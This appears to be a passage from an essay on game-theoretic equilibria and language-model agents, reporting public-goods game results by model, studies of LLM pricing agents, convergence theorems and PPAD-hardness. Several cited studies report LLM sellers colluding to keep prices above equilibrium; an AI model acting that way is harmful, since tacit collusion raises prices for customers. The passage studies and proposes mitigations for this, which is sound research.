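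Cooperation doesn't always pay, however. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested groups of identical agents in a game where a group that fails to raise a target sum loses everything with probability p. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. If the group reaches the target in equilibrium, each keeps 20. The table shows how often groups did worse than in the worst Nash equilibrium, which is the one where nobody pays:

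| Model | p above 0.5 | p below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 25% | 80% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 93% | 100% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 100% | 100% |

When p is 0.3, for example, paying nothing yields 28 on average and is the only equilibrium. The agents paid anyway, although comparing 28 with 20 requires no search.

In simulated markets, language models often keep prices above the one-round equilibrium. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found this with DeepSeek-V3.1, though the size of the effect depended on the prompt. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the equilibrium, while expected fines brought them close to it. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that chose a price every period from the raw price history could keep prices high against copies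 of themselves. Agents moved towards the competitive level when they instead received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a probability distribution over prices.

The number of agents also affects convergence. In representative runs from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices converged by period 196 with three identical language-model sellers and by period 531 with four, but not within 1,000 periods with five. The four sellers colluded at prices between $1.55 and $1.65, so the lack of convergence with five may benefit customers.

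Theory also gives reason for optimism. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proved that agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they learn to predict one another and respond well to those predictions. The theorem assumes that each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to what the others will actually do, and it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. It does not limit how long this takes, so it is consistent with PPAD-hardness.

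### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that the hardness rarely matters. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes NP-completeness, once seen as a reason to give up on a problem, as "a starting point to try other approaches", because modern tools solve or approximate many practical cases well. In a later post on the same blog, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP. The solver benchmarks fit this view, as do Bichler and colleagues' markets, where 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB reached competitive prices.

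The comparison with NP-complete problems is imperfect, though, because independent agents must arrive at the same equilibrium through their own learning, while a delivery company needs only one good route from one solver. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, pairs of sellers who learned only from their own profits or by reinforcement learning took a median of 600,000 periods to settle, which is 68 years at one price change an hour. Pairs that used the rival's price to work out what their other possible prices would have earned needed fewer than 10,000 periods.

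The other reading is that the hardness matters most when many agents have partly conflicting interests. Solvers do poorly when payoffs are negatively correlated, learning becomes less stable as players are added, and gradient methods fail in some two-against-two team games. Repetition also helps less in larger groups. Michael Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 that threats of retaliation make an equilibrium of a repeated two-player game easy to compute, but Christian Borgs and colleagues proved in 2008 that finding one is PPAD-hard with three or more players.

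There is still little direct evidence for this second view. The simulations with several players used few actions and particular learning rules, and the language models departed from equilibrium in games simple enough to solve by hand. The simulation argument links slow learning to hard computation only for a learning rule that has to work in every game. To show that hardness causes the failures in practice, an experiment would need large games with many players in which both the agents and good solvers fail.
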